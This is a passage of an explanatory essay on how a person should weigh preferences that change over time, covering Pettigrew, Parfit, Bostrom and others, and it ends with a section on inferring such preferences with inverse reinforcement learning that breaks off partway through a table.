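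There are other ways to combine numbers, such as taking the median. Pettigrew defends weighted averages by arguing that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the people it represents. In his example, three friends value the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and darts at 6, 9 and 3. If a compromise gives the cinema 6 and darts 1, raising darts to 4 would bring it closer to all three friends. He argues that for every compromise other than a weighted average, some alternative is closer to everyone. He treats each set of utilities like a point on a map and measures the straight-line distance between them. He also assumes that the utilities are already on one scale.

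### Keeping beliefs and utilities apart

The formula averages utilities over time but uses only the present self's beliefs. Pettigrew's reason is that all beliefs have the same aim, to get the facts right. A present self who responds properly to evidence has already taken account of what past selves knew and what future selves are likely to learn. Future selves could complain if the present self considered only its present values, but not if it relied on its own best estimate of the facts.

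A simpler method would combine each self's beliefs and utilities into an overall value for each option, then average those values across selves. If every self preferred x to y, x would have the higher average. But people can agree for conflicting reasons, like Isaak and Jeremy, who chose the same restaurant because they disagreed about the menu. Pettigrew also imagines two historians who doubt a theory that only a certain pair of documents could prove. Each has found one of the documents and thinks it unlikely that the other historian has found the second. The average of the probabilities they give the theory is low, although their combined evidence proves it.

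Another of his examples shows how averaging beliefs and utilities separately can override a preference that everyone shares. Maura and Noni can stay at home, which each values at 0, or see a film they know only by its title, *Washington*. Maura would value it at 3 if it is a biography of the president and at −5 if it is a political drama set in the city. Noni's values are the other way round. Maura is 75% confident that it is the biography, and Noni is 75% confident that it is the drama, so each values going at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, and both prefer to go. But their average utility is −1 for either kind of film, so going scores −1 whatever the probabilities, and staying at home scores higher. The arithmetic would be the same if Maura and Noni were earlier and later selves of one person.

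This may seem a strange way to treat two people who both want to go out, but averaging their overall values also has an odd result. Going scores 1, so they set off. If they then learn which film is showing, they agree on the facts, and the average falls to −1 whichever film it is, so they go home. Nobody with a single set of beliefs and a single utility function would choose an outing that they expected to abandon whatever they found out.

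Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that this kind of conflict is hard to avoid. Suppose a combined ranking must respect every preference that all the individuals share, and must also fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function. Under certain technical conditions, the only rules that do both adopt one individual's ranking. If the combined ranking must also favor one option over another whenever at least one individual does and nobody has the opposite preference, no rule works. Exceptions are possible when some individuals' beliefs or utilities are combinations of the others'.

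Better information about the selves would not remove the obstacle that Mongin's theorem presents, so a person has to choose which requirement to give up. Pettigrew gives up the requirement to respect every shared preference. The conflict arises because the individuals have different beliefs. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if everyone has the same beliefs, a group can respect shared preferences by adding up weighted utilities. Pettigrew's method in effect treats all the other selves as if they had the present self's beliefs. With a fixed set of selves, it can therefore override a shared preference only when some self's beliefs differ from the present self's.

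### How much detail to include

The answer in the cinema example also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If the only outcomes are "see *Washington*" and "stay at home", both people value seeing the film at 1, so the average is 1. If we also specify which kind of film it is, the average becomes −1. *Stable Aggregation of Preferences* (Hild, 2001) proved that almost any rule that pools utilities separately from beliefs is unstable in this way. With some rules, the combined preference can reverse repeatedly as the description becomes more detailed. *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, 2003) calls this "flipping".

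Pettigrew replies that the right level of detail is one at which no past, present or possible future self would care about any further detail. If someone only ever cares about pleasure and pain, the description should cover all the pleasure and pain but needn't mention Mozart's height. More detail would leave every self's utilities unchanged, and so could not reverse the ranking. This answers the objection in principle, provided that such a level exists. In practice, nobody can list everything they might one day care about, and because adding detail can reverse the ranking at any stage, a nearly complete description may still give the wrong answer.

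These reversals may be rarer within one life than between two people, since a person's later beliefs usually grow out of their earlier ones. Pettigrew's main example of one within a single life is less convincing than the cinema example. He is deciding whether to adopt a child, Sophie, who may be an introvert or an extrovert. Each of his possible selves, now, in five years and in ten years, values adopting at 2 and not adopting at 1. When he includes Sophie's temperament in the description and weights the three dates equally, he calculates that adopting scores 0, so not adopting wins. But his figures include a one-in-three chance that, by the tenth year, he has become certain of the wrong temperament. If he can become certain only of her true temperament, adopting scores 2 again and wins, as it does for every self.

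### Putting two selves on one scale

Utilities, like temperatures, are measured on scales with an arbitrary zero and unit. When researchers measure one self's utilities through gambles, as with Jill's apple and banana, they can pick any two numbers for the worst and best outcomes, and other numbers would describe the same preferences just as well. Averaging the utilities of different selves without a common scale is therefore like averaging Celsius temperatures from the northern hemisphere with Fahrenheit temperatures from the southern.

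The choice of scale can decide what Aneri should do. In Pettigrew's numbers, her future police self values police work at 10 and conservation work at 1. Halving both, to 5 and 0.5, leaves that self's preferences unchanged. But the average for police work is then 3w + 5(1 − w), which is below 5 if her present self has any weight, so police work loses. Subtracting 6 from both numbers would also make it lose. In an election, subtracting 6 from all of one voter's utilities would not change the result, because every candidate's total would fall equally. Here only the total for police work falls, because the police self will exist only if Aneri joins the police. Averaging therefore requires her selves' utilities to share a zero as well as a unit.

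Economists have long debated how to compare utilities between people, and in 2015 the philosopher R. A. Briggs raised the same problem for one person's selves at different times. Harsanyi proposed using empathy to make such comparisons. Aneri asks herself whether she would rather be her friend Ben in one situation or her friend Camille in another. If she can rank such combinations, and gambles on them, her answers place Ben's and Camille's utilities on one scale. She could try the same with her future self, but future selves are often hardest to imagine in the decisions that most need a comparison. Pettigrew doubts he could judge whether it would be worse for him to lose his job now or, as a parent, to see his child lose theirs. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that preferences of this kind make more sense than critics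 have supposed, but still aren't a promising way to defend the view that well-being consists in getting what one prefers.

Another proposal, the zero-one rule, gives every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and every self's best outcome a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects that imagining a more extreme outcome would then change the utilities of other outcomes. Suppose Michael gives a lemon ice cream a utility of 0.4. He then imagines a new worst outcome, as far below the old one as the old one was below his best. On the new scale the ice cream rises to 0.7, although Michael doesn't like it any more than before. The same could happen to someone who becomes a parent, since losing a child may be worse than any outcome they faced before.

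The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested comparing moral theories differently, by finding two outcomes that both theories value equally and using them as fixed points. Aneri can't use eating chocolate and vanilla ice cream as her fixed points, even if she expects to like both just as much after joining the police as before. A complete outcome includes her job, and as her values adapt, she values outcomes with police work more and outcomes with conservation work less. Leaving the job out of the description doesn't help, because the value of "eating chocolate ice cream" is then an average over the complete outcomes it might belong to. If the ice cream itself adds very little, and Aneri now thinks the two jobs equally likely, that average is about 4 for her present self. It is about 10 for her police self, who knows which job she has.

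The difference it makes to have chocolate instead of vanilla may stay the same over time. That would give her selves at different times a common unit, but not a common zero.

Pettigrew's own proposal is to compare a change over time with a difference at one time. Looking back after joining the police, Aneri might judge that police work had risen in her estimation by three and a half times the gap that used to separate the two jobs, and that conservation work had fallen by twice that gap. The old gap was 5 − 3 = 2, so police work is now worth 3 + 7 = 10 and conservation work is worth 5 − 4 = 1. These two judgments are enough to fix both the zero and the unit. (Pettigrew only asks people to judge when a change and a gap are equal, so Aneri would have to look for outcomes where they match.)

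He thinks this is a reasonable question because people can answer it without knowing the absolute strength of any desire. But judging how far a desire has grown means comparing its strength for two selves, and a sceptic about such comparisons will doubt that people can do this. The judgment also relies on memory. If all of a person's desires doubled in strength overnight, that person would rank everything as before and accept the same gambles, so their choices would not reveal the change. The person could notice it only by remembering how much they used to care. Aneri also needs the answer before she chooses, when she can't yet look back, so she would have to predict it or ask serving officers how their own feelings had changed.

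Whether utilities at different times can be put on a common scale, even in principle, depends on what utilities are. Some theorists think they only represent a person's preferences. On that view, doubling the strength of every desire changes nothing, and there may be no fact about how one self's unit of utility compares with another's. Pettigrew believes that strength of desire is a real feature of the mind, which also shows in how much people hope for something and how disappointed they are when they don't get it. If he is right, a correct scale exists, and the problem is how to measure desires on it.

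Even one self's utilities can be difficult to measure. Pettigrew admits that people's willingness to take risks doesn't always reflect how strongly they want something, just as a thermometer can misread. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that for some life-changing choices, gambles are bound to give the wrong value. Using gambles to measure how much a climber values reaching the summit of Everest means comparing a gamble with a guaranteed summit. But the risk of failure is part of what makes the climb valuable, and a guaranteed summit has no such risk. Randell adds that describing the outcome as "reaching the summit after a risky climb" doesn't help, because guaranteeing success still removes the risk. She thinks the same problem affects choices such as becoming a teacher, where part of the value may lie in facing the risk of growing jaded and still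 managing to help students.

### Values a person cannot know in advance

Even with a common scale, a person may not know what numbers to assign. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience "transformative" if it changes a person's values and also teaches them something they could not have learned without it. Tasting durian for the first time teaches people what it tastes like, but rarely changes what they value. Becoming a parent may do both. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul argued that people who have never had children cannot know what being a parent will be like for them, so they cannot know its utility or calculate whether having a child has a higher expected utility than not having one.

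This objection concerns what people can know, so it doesn't by itself show that the utility doesn't exist. Pettigrew notes that Paul hints in places at a stronger claim, that the utility isn't settled before the choice. That would be an obstacle in principle, but he thinks her examples don't establish the claim. If utility measured pleasure, for instance, how much pleasure parenthood would bring someone could already be settled even if they couldn't find it out.

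His main reply is to treat the unknown utility like any other uncertainty. Suppose that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Someone who has no reason to think they differ from other parents can use these percentages as probabilities, which gives an expected utility of

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 3 + 0.3 \times (-12) = -0.8$$

If remaining childless is worth 0 to them, they should not have a child. The same step works in the Aggregate Utility Solution, where the list of possible outcomes already includes the different values a future self might have.

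Paul answers that people who decide this way rely on data about others and don't make the choice their own. Pettigrew replies that they use the data as evidence about their own future values, which is different from following the majority on a moral question. Paul thinks people should instead decide by asking themselves how much they want to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew objects that this ignores most of what matters about having a child, and that people could just as well consider only the moral value of each choice.

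Sarah Moss raises a different difficulty about the percentages. The figures for all parents may not hold for adoptive parents, or for parents with as much family help as this person would have. Someone who cannot rule this out does not know how likely each utility is, and Moss argues that people should base decisions on what they know. Pettigrew points out that a doctor has the same problem when a treatment cured 98% of patients in a trial but might work less well for patients like the doctor's own. If Moss is right, the problem comes from limited evidence and also affects many decisions that are not transformative.

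The scope of Paul's objection is also unclear. *Transformative experience and the shark problem* (2020) points out that, in Paul's own view, people can judge being eaten alive by sharks worse than certain other outcomes without knowing what it is like. The paper argues that it is implausible to allow this judgment but rule out any comparison between having and not having children.

In *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015), Elizabeth Harman defends relying on what parents report but discusses one way it could mislead. Parents can reasonably be glad that their children exist even if having them made their own lives worse, so they may describe parenthood as better for them than it was. These reports also bring back the problem of scale. If one parent answers 10 and another answers 3, the first may value being a parent more or may simply use higher numbers. Someone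 deciding whether to adopt would have to convert both answers into the units they now use for everything else they care about.

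## How much should past and future preferences count?

Anyone who averages over their past, present and future selves must decide how much weight to give each one, and philosophers disagree about the right weights. Some count only the preferences a person has now. Others weight all times of life equally, or give more weight to selves with a closer psychological connection to the present one. Still others count a preference only while the person holds it. Each view leads to a conclusion that is hard to accept in at least one realistic case. The disagreement is partly about what a person is, but more about what makes a life go well.

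### Only the present, or every time equally

Derek Parfit described a "present-aim theory", according to which people should act on what they care about now. On the simplest version, someone who cares nothing about their old age has no reason to save for it. The theory's best support is a challenge to egoists that Henry Sidgwick raised and Parfit developed. An egoist asks why anyone should give up their own happiness for somebody else's. Sidgwick pointed out that the egoist can equally be asked why anyone should give up a pleasure today for a greater one later. If it matters who receives a benefit, it is unclear why it shouldn't also matter when they receive it.

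Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, answers that when people make sacrifices for their own future, they receive the benefit themselves. A person who puts up with the dentist today will have better teeth later, but gets nothing in return for suffering on a stranger's behalf. This supports temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of a good or harm within a life doesn't matter in itself. Neutrality still allows people to give a benefit less weight if they may not live to enjoy it.

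Someone who favors the present self could reply that today's self suffers the dentist's drill and is never repaid. Brink answers that a momentary self doesn't last long enough to act or to be repaid, and that longer stretches of a life overlap, so we can't say which of them should be repaid for a sacrifice. He thinks the agent is the whole person, who acts through the present self much as a nation acts through its government.

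Brink's neutrality applies to what is good for a person, and it doesn't give every preference equal weight. He notes that people can often avoid a conflict between present and future ideals, because what they do now shapes what they will come to value. Where they can't, he would count only worthwhile ideals. If both ideals are equally worthwhile, as when a career in sport would rule out later success in another profession, the person should look for a compromise. If none exists, they could toss a coin. This approach assumes that some ideals are better than others whatever anyone prefers, so it doesn't help people who think a good life consists in getting what one wants.

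In *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman (2017) reviews a newer theory, Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality". Hedden holds that all requirements of rationality concern a single moment, and that a person's attitudes at other times bear on a decision only in the way other people's attitudes do. If someone wants on Sunday to run on Monday, that wish would then have no more authority over their decision on Monday than a neighbour's wish. Hedden also thinks there is only one rational set of ultimate preferences, so if a person's selves at two times disagree about what ultimately matters, at least one of them is wrong. He therefore doesn't tell people to satisfy whatever preferences they happen to have.

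Lenman objects that this has little to do with real people, who never have preferences about every detail of a possible world. He imagines a Professor Lucky who decides everything at random and, by luck, always decides correctly. She would meet Hedden's standard, but hardly anyone would call her rational. The theory also offers little help to a person whose values have changed and who needs to find out which self was wrong.

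### Closeness to the present self

Parfit also defended a middle position. He thought people have special reason to care about their own future because of psychological connections such as memories, intentions and character traits. These connections usually weaken over time, so he thought it could be rational to care less about one's distant future. Pettigrew suggests weighting a person's different selves partly by the strength of these connections, and he counts shared values as another connection.

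Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she should still refuse, because the older man is in some important sense not the person she made the promise to.

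Brink objects that, on Parfit's view, an addict who would become a very different person by quitting has less reason to quit, because the benefits would go to a self with weaker connections to the present one. Yet quitting is just what prudence recommends. Brink also argues that a chain of connections makes someone the same person, even if its two ends have little in common, so every part of a life is equally part of it. Parfit had compared the parts of a life to members of an extended family, who are all equally relatives, though people may still leave their money to their children and not to their cousins. Brink replies that a life is more like something the whole family owns, which it ought to share equally. Parfit could accept Brink's account of identity and still say that connection is what people have reason to care about.

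### Abandoned ambitions

As a small boy, R. M. Hare wanted to be an engine driver. He imagined being offered the job at 18, when he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, and asked whether his old ambition should count at all. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Many childhood wishes no longer apply once the child's interests change, because the child wants the job only if they will still like trains. But Parfit says that when he was young he wanted to be a poet whether or not he would still want it later.

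Pettigrew argues that past preferences sometimes count. In one example, Roshni's late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped she would go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going, but it seems reasonable for her to go because of her grandmother's hopes. Pettigrew thinks people can owe something similar to their own past selves. In another example, Blandine spent years practising music and studying instead of seeing friends, and now suddenly cares only about physics. She has a university place because of her earlier selves, so he thinks she must give their love of music some weight.

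However, he adds that an act counts as a sacrifice only if the person neither expects nor aims at a return. Otherwise, people could put others in their debt by doing them unwanted favours. A girl who practises every evening to become a musician is aiming at a return, so on this account her later self owes her nothing. Her later self has an obligation only if she worked to keep her options open, which is not why most people pursue an ambition.

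Another test case is Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past preferences don't count, it seems he should call one, and many people find that hard to accept. Pettigrew's explanation is that Bill still has his old values and is only tempted to act against them. Pettigrew contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. Few people would object to her calling a priest, although her atheism lasted almost as long as Bill's. If Pettigrew has described the two cases correctly, neither judgment depends on past preferences.

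### Preferences that count only while a person holds them

Hare's rule gives Sunday's plan to run no weight of its own on Monday. *Desire Satisfactionism and Time* (Sarch, 2013) uses the name strong concurrentism for views like this, on which a preference counts only if it is about the moment at which the person holds it. Strong concurrentism explains why the Greek scholar can disregard his old wish to drive an engine, since by the time he could drive one he no longer wants to. But it ignores preferences about the past. The philosopher Phil Bricker describes a man who achieves all the goals of his youth and in old age looks back on them with disgust. Sarch thinks this regret makes the man's life go worse if welfare consists in getting what one wants, and strong concurrentism can't explain why.

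Sarch therefore prefers a weaker version that also counts preferences about other times. The drawback is that abandoned preferences, such as Bill's atheism if he really has lost it, can count again. Chris Heathwood calls this paternalistic. Sarch replies that anyone who equates welfare with getting what one wants should accept the result.

*Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) discusses someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they don't. Suppose this person, Nadia, would have the following utilities after each choice.

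| | Utility of being married | Utility of being single |
|---|---|---|
| If Nadia marries | 6 | 8 |
| If Nadia stays single | 5 | 2 |

Nadia will wish she had chosen differently whether she marries or stays single. Bykvist argues that a person's feelings about a life count only while they are leading it. On this view, Nadia should compare the 6 she would give married life while married with the 2 she would give single life while single, and marry. This assumes that her two possible selves would use the same scale.

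Pettigrew accepts the same comparison between future selves, though he also counts what the person wants now. He imagines a choice between two set menus, each with a pill that changes the diner's tastes. The first pill makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and the dessert is sorbet. The second makes the diner hate both, chocolate slightly less, and the dessert is chocolate. The diner ends up preferring chocolate with either menu, but the sorbet menu is clearly better. For the same reason, he rejects the common argument "I'll be glad I did it". Someone choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one may be glad to have read whichever they pick, and still be much happier after the cheerful one.

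### Do longer-held preferences count for more?

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom asks whether a preference counts for more if a person has held it for longer. In his example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours. Alice spends both hours wanting a wall to be yellow. Bob wants it to be blue during his first hour and green during his second. Someone will paint the wall after they die, and nothing else distinguishes their preferences. If duration doesn't matter, the three colours are equally good. Bostrom argues that yellow is best, because it gives Alice everything she wanted, while blue or green would give Bob only half of what he wanted.

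Counting each preference once, however brief, would also give people more influence for changing their minds. If Bob's favourite colour drifted smoothly from blue to green, he would have infinitely many slightly different preferences and could outvote a thousand people like Alice. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, a preference's weight is proportional to how long the person holds it. Yellow then gets a weight of 120 minutes, and blue and green get 60 minutes each. He excludes time spent unconscious, since otherwise someone who wanted to be king could strengthen their claim by sleeping for thousands of years.

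He also argues against counting only a person's most recent preference. According to special relativity, which of a distant person's preferences is the most recent can depend on how fast the observer is moving, and he finds it absurd that moral obligations should depend on that. (The argument doesn't apply to people deciding for themselves, who can go by their own clocks.)

Bostrom's hardest case is a sailor, Simbad, who wanted a burial at sea all his life but in his last week asks for a grave beside his wife. Weighing the two wishes by duration alone would strongly favor the sea. Bostrom still gives several reasons to respect the later wish. Simbad may have been better informed at the end, or may always have wanted whatever ending suited his life best. If none of these reasons applied, Bostrom would choose the burial at sea.

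His rule is less conservative than this example suggests, because it counts future years too. If a woman wanted to be a lawyer from 15 to 35 and will want to teach from 35 to 80, the rule counts 45 years for teaching and 20 for law. It favours the old preference mainly when people change their minds often or late in life.

### Learning to want what one will get

If future satisfaction counts, people can raise their score by changing what they want. Suppose an activist has always valued living in her oppressive society at 2, and she values the slightly freer society she could help bring about at 4. If she gave up and adapted, she would come to value the oppressive society at 10. With equal weights for her past, present and future selves, giving up scores (2 + 2 + 10)/3, or about 4.7, and activism scores 4, so the method ranks adapting to oppression above reducing it.

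Pettigrew finds this intolerable and considers two restrictions. The first gives no weight to selves whose values are morally unacceptable. This would handle the activist's case but not milder ones, such as an artist who drops her ideals for others that are easier to satisfy. The second gives a self less weight the further its values are from the person's present ones, considering only outcomes the decision could produce. The activist's adapted self would then count for less than a third, and if its weight fell below a quarter, activism would be the better choice.

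The second restriction protects people's present values whether or not they are worth protecting. Pettigrew applies it to Fernando, who can irrevocably sign up to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Suppose signing is worth 8 to him now and 3 to his retired self, and refusing is worth 5 now and 7 later. With equal weights, refusing scores 6 and signing scores 5.5. Signing scores higher only if his present self gets more than four sevenths of the weight. If a preference counts only while he holds it, his retired self's preferences should decide, because he will be living on the pension then.

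Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign, because his retired self's values are far from his present ones. If his retired self cared ten times as much about the portraits, those values would be even further away and would get even less weight. But signing would remain the better choice only if the weight fell quickly enough to offset the stronger preference.

Burri reverses the case. Fernanda would like to spend the money on portraits, but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself now to spending it on portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give her retired self more weight, because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this too, since it does not fix the weights.

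In Pettigrew's 2018 draft, the retired Fernando wanted the money for his children, and Pettigrew reached the same verdict. A wish to provide for one's children is harder to dismiss than a wish for portraits, even if both are equally far from what Fernando wants now. This suggests that people who agree with the verdict in the published version are responding to the merits of charity and portraits as much as to the distance between Fernando's selves.

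### A sure loss across time

Giving extra weight to the present self creates another problem, because the weights change as the present self changes, and a dealer can exploit this. Suppose Maya is due to receive ten chocolates on Thursday and ten on Friday. Well in advance, she values a Friday chocolate at 90% of a Thursday one, but when Thursday comes, she values it at only 50%.

| | Thursday | Friday |
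|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 |
| In advance, she swaps 8 of Thursday's for 9 more on Friday | 2 | 19 |
| On Thursday, she swaps 12 of Friday's for 7 more that day | 9 | 7 |

Each swap looks good to her at the time. The nine Friday chocolates are worth 8.1 Thursday ones to her when she makes the first swap, and the twelve are worth only six Thursday ones when she makes the second. But she ends up with fewer chocolates on both days than if she hadn't traded.

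Pettigrew describes how Arif Ahmed uses this kind of loss to argue against Parfit. Much of what is in a person's mind now will be gone in an hour, so their connection to their later selves weakens quickly at first. It hardly weakens between a year from now and a year and an hour from now. Someone who discounts by connection will therefore discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, as a hyperbolic discounter does. If they discount in the same way on every date, their preferences will reverse as the outcomes get closer, and a dealer can exploit the reversals. Ahmed concludes that discounting by connection is irrational.

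Pettigrew denies that a rational person must discount in the same way on every date. A woman may feel closer to tomorrow's self on the day her child is born than on an ordinary Friday. He concedes that people whose days are all alike can still be exploited, but he denies that this makes them irrational. He imagines preferring a ticket for *Hamilton* in the morning and one for *In the Heights* in the afternoon. He might pay for the first ticket and then pay again to switch, when he could have had the second for nothing. But he has no reason to expect those offers. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have avoided the loss, but if the morning's choice had been final, he would have ended up with the show his actual morning self liked less. No set of preferences does better by every self's standards whatever the offers are.

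Pettigrew thinks inconsistent beliefs differ from changing utilities. If someone is more confident that Andi is under five feet tall than that Andi is under six feet, a bookmaker can also sell them a set of bets that is sure to lose. But because the utility function is fixed in this case, we can prove that some consistent set of beliefs would do better on average across all bets. When utilities change, there is no fixed standard for calculating that average.

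This is a good reply to the threat from dealers, who may never turn up, but people can cause such losses without a dealer. In a variation on the Russian nobleman case that Hedden discusses, the man gives generously to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative causes in old age, and the gifts cancel out. Both selves could agree that he might as well have kept the money. Hedden replies that standards of rationality apply to single actions, not sequences of them, so steady intentions, like a good memory, are useful but not rationally required. Even if he is right, someone who foresees the change has a practical reason to prevent the waste. For example, a theatregoer who knows he will switch in the afternoon can decline to pay for *Hamilton* in the morning.

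Fixing the weights for life would also prevent the loss. Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to fix them is to make them equal, but he objects that people would then have to act for distant selves they don't see themselves in, and the activist would again have reason to give up.

### Which self do economists trust?

Economists who advise governments have to choose, as outsiders, between a person's selves at different times. Behavioural welfare economics is the study of what makes people better off when their choices conflict. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, describe several rules for making this choice. One is to trust the present self, in keeping with the idea that consumers are the best judges of their own welfare. Another is to let an early self bind the later ones, though economists would accept this only if the early self was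 a far-sighted planner. A third is to follow the majority of selves. A fourth, which Mitrouchev and Buonomo attribute to Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, is to give all the weight to an especially rational self.

Mitrouchev and Buonomo find all these rules arbitrary. If 51 selves outvote 49, the 51 may be the impulsive ones. A person's preferences can also conflict within the years from 30 to 40, which economists might trust as the most mature, and people differ about when they understood their lives best. Mitrouchev and Buonomo quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who points out that an impulsive choice may lead to one of the best experiences of someone's life, even if they decided against it beforehand and regret it afterwards.

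They propose first settling what makes someone the same person over time. They consider psychological connections, the body, the story people tell about their own lives, and social relations, and conclude that philosophers agree on none of them. To show why the answer might matter, they give the example of John, who wants at one time to stay in academia and at another to travel the world. If psychological connections such as rational preferences make him one person, economists might treat his decision to leave as a mistake. If his life story makes him one person, each choice could be right for its own time.

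Some disputes depend on what a person is. Brink's argument from compensation works only if the person who bears a cost is the one who later benefits, and the nobleman's wife needs to know whether the man asking her is the man she promised. But Mitrouchev and Buonomo admit that their approach doesn't determine which preference is better for John. Even if everyone agreed that John, Fernanda and Nadia each remain one person, they could still disagree about whether Fernanda should buy the portraits and whether Nadia should marry. Those questions depend on whether a good life consists in getting what one prefers, when one has to prefer it, and whether some preferences are better than others.

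## Can an AI system learn and represent preferences that conflict over time?

An AI system can learn and represent preferences that conflict over time, but its developers have to add assumptions that a person's behaviour alone doesn't justify. To learn the preferences, the system needs an assumption about which choices were mistakes. To represent them with a single reward function and still act consistently, it needs to keep track of the past, and somebody has to decide which plan it will follow when the person's earlier and later plans conflict.

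The main method for learning preferences from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for the behaviour that maximises a given reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the method's largest published use, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. But many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and neither computer scientists nor the economists who work on the same problem have a general solution.

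### Preference or mistake?

Most of these methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips. They would conclude that someone who smokes every day but wishes they didn't likes smoking. To avoid this mistake, a system has to work out both what a person wants and how they fall short of it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the second part the "planner", which covers everything that turns a person's reward function into actions, including biases and lapses.

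The Monday runner may value the run but have a planner that fails when the bed is warm, or she may value the rest but have a planner that produces unrealistic resolutions. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. So even a complete account of what the runner would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever a helper then does for her, its loss under at least one reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

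Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and find that choosing the simplest one doesn't resolve the ambiguity. One very simple explanation is that the runner values nothing and her planner produces her behaviour regardless. Another is that she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward. A third reverses both parts, so that she is penalised for whatever she does and always picks the worst option. These explanations need little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation must contain. A sensible explanation probably takes a longer program, because it also has to specify details such as how strongly a warm bed tempts her. And every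 sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length in which she hates everything she seems to like and her planner aims at what she hates.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a gap in this argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They argue that no reasonable language would be like this, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

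People nevertheless guess one another's preferences fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about what is worth wanting and what counts as a lapse, which they didn't learn from observation alone. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a more optimistic account, in which a system can infer some of a person's values from others because they support one another. For example, if the runner wants to stay healthy, she probably also wants to avoid heart disease, even if nobody has seen her make a choice about it. But this inference itself relies on an assumption about how values fit together, and it doesn't settle the conflict between her two selves, who may agree that running is healthy but disagree about how much that matters on Monday morning.

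### Modelling temptation

One way to add an assumption is to build a particular human weakness into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this with hyperbolic discounting. In its main example, a person walks towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a donut shop on the way.

Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, while the café is worth 3 on arrival and 3 one step later. The person divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. From a starting point three steps from the donut shop and five from the café, the two are worth

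$$\text{Donut: } \frac{10}{4} - \frac{10}{5} = 0.5 \qquad \text{Café: } \frac{3}{6} + \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.93$$

so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, with the café still two steps away, the donut is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5 and the café only 3/3 + 3/4 = 1.75. A naive person takes the short route and gives in. A sophisticated person takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

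Evans and colleagues use a person's route to infer what they prefer and how they make decisions. Their program compares many possible people, who differ in their utilities, how steeply they discount future rewards, whether they foresee temptation, what they know and how often they make mistakes. It calculates how likely each would have been to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. In one test, a person ate at the donut shop twice and once took the long way round to the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the person preferred donuts and took the detour by mistake. Evans and colleagues' model, which includes hyperbolic discounting, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café.

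When 50 people saw the same three routes, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with their model, but it is close to an even split. In another experiment, people weren't told what the walker knew, and they tended to explain the routes by ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop was open. A few routes are therefore weak evidence of temptation.

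The model can infer that what someone chooses most often isn't always what they prefer, but only because it defines preference by the undiscounted totals, which in the example are 6 for the café and 0 for the donut. This definition favours what the person wants when planning the walk over what they want at the shop door. A developer who favoured the latter could use the same equations and conclude that a helper should recommend the donut.

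### What a discounter's choices leave open

Even if a system knows exactly how someone discounts future rewards, it may be unable to work out what they want. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which a person can buy a gym membership, then exercise or go home, and later enjoy the benefits if they exercised. In the table below, Petra has the rewards from that example, and Hugo has different rewards that lead to the same behaviour.

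| Reward | Petra | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising, one step later | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits, one step after that | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

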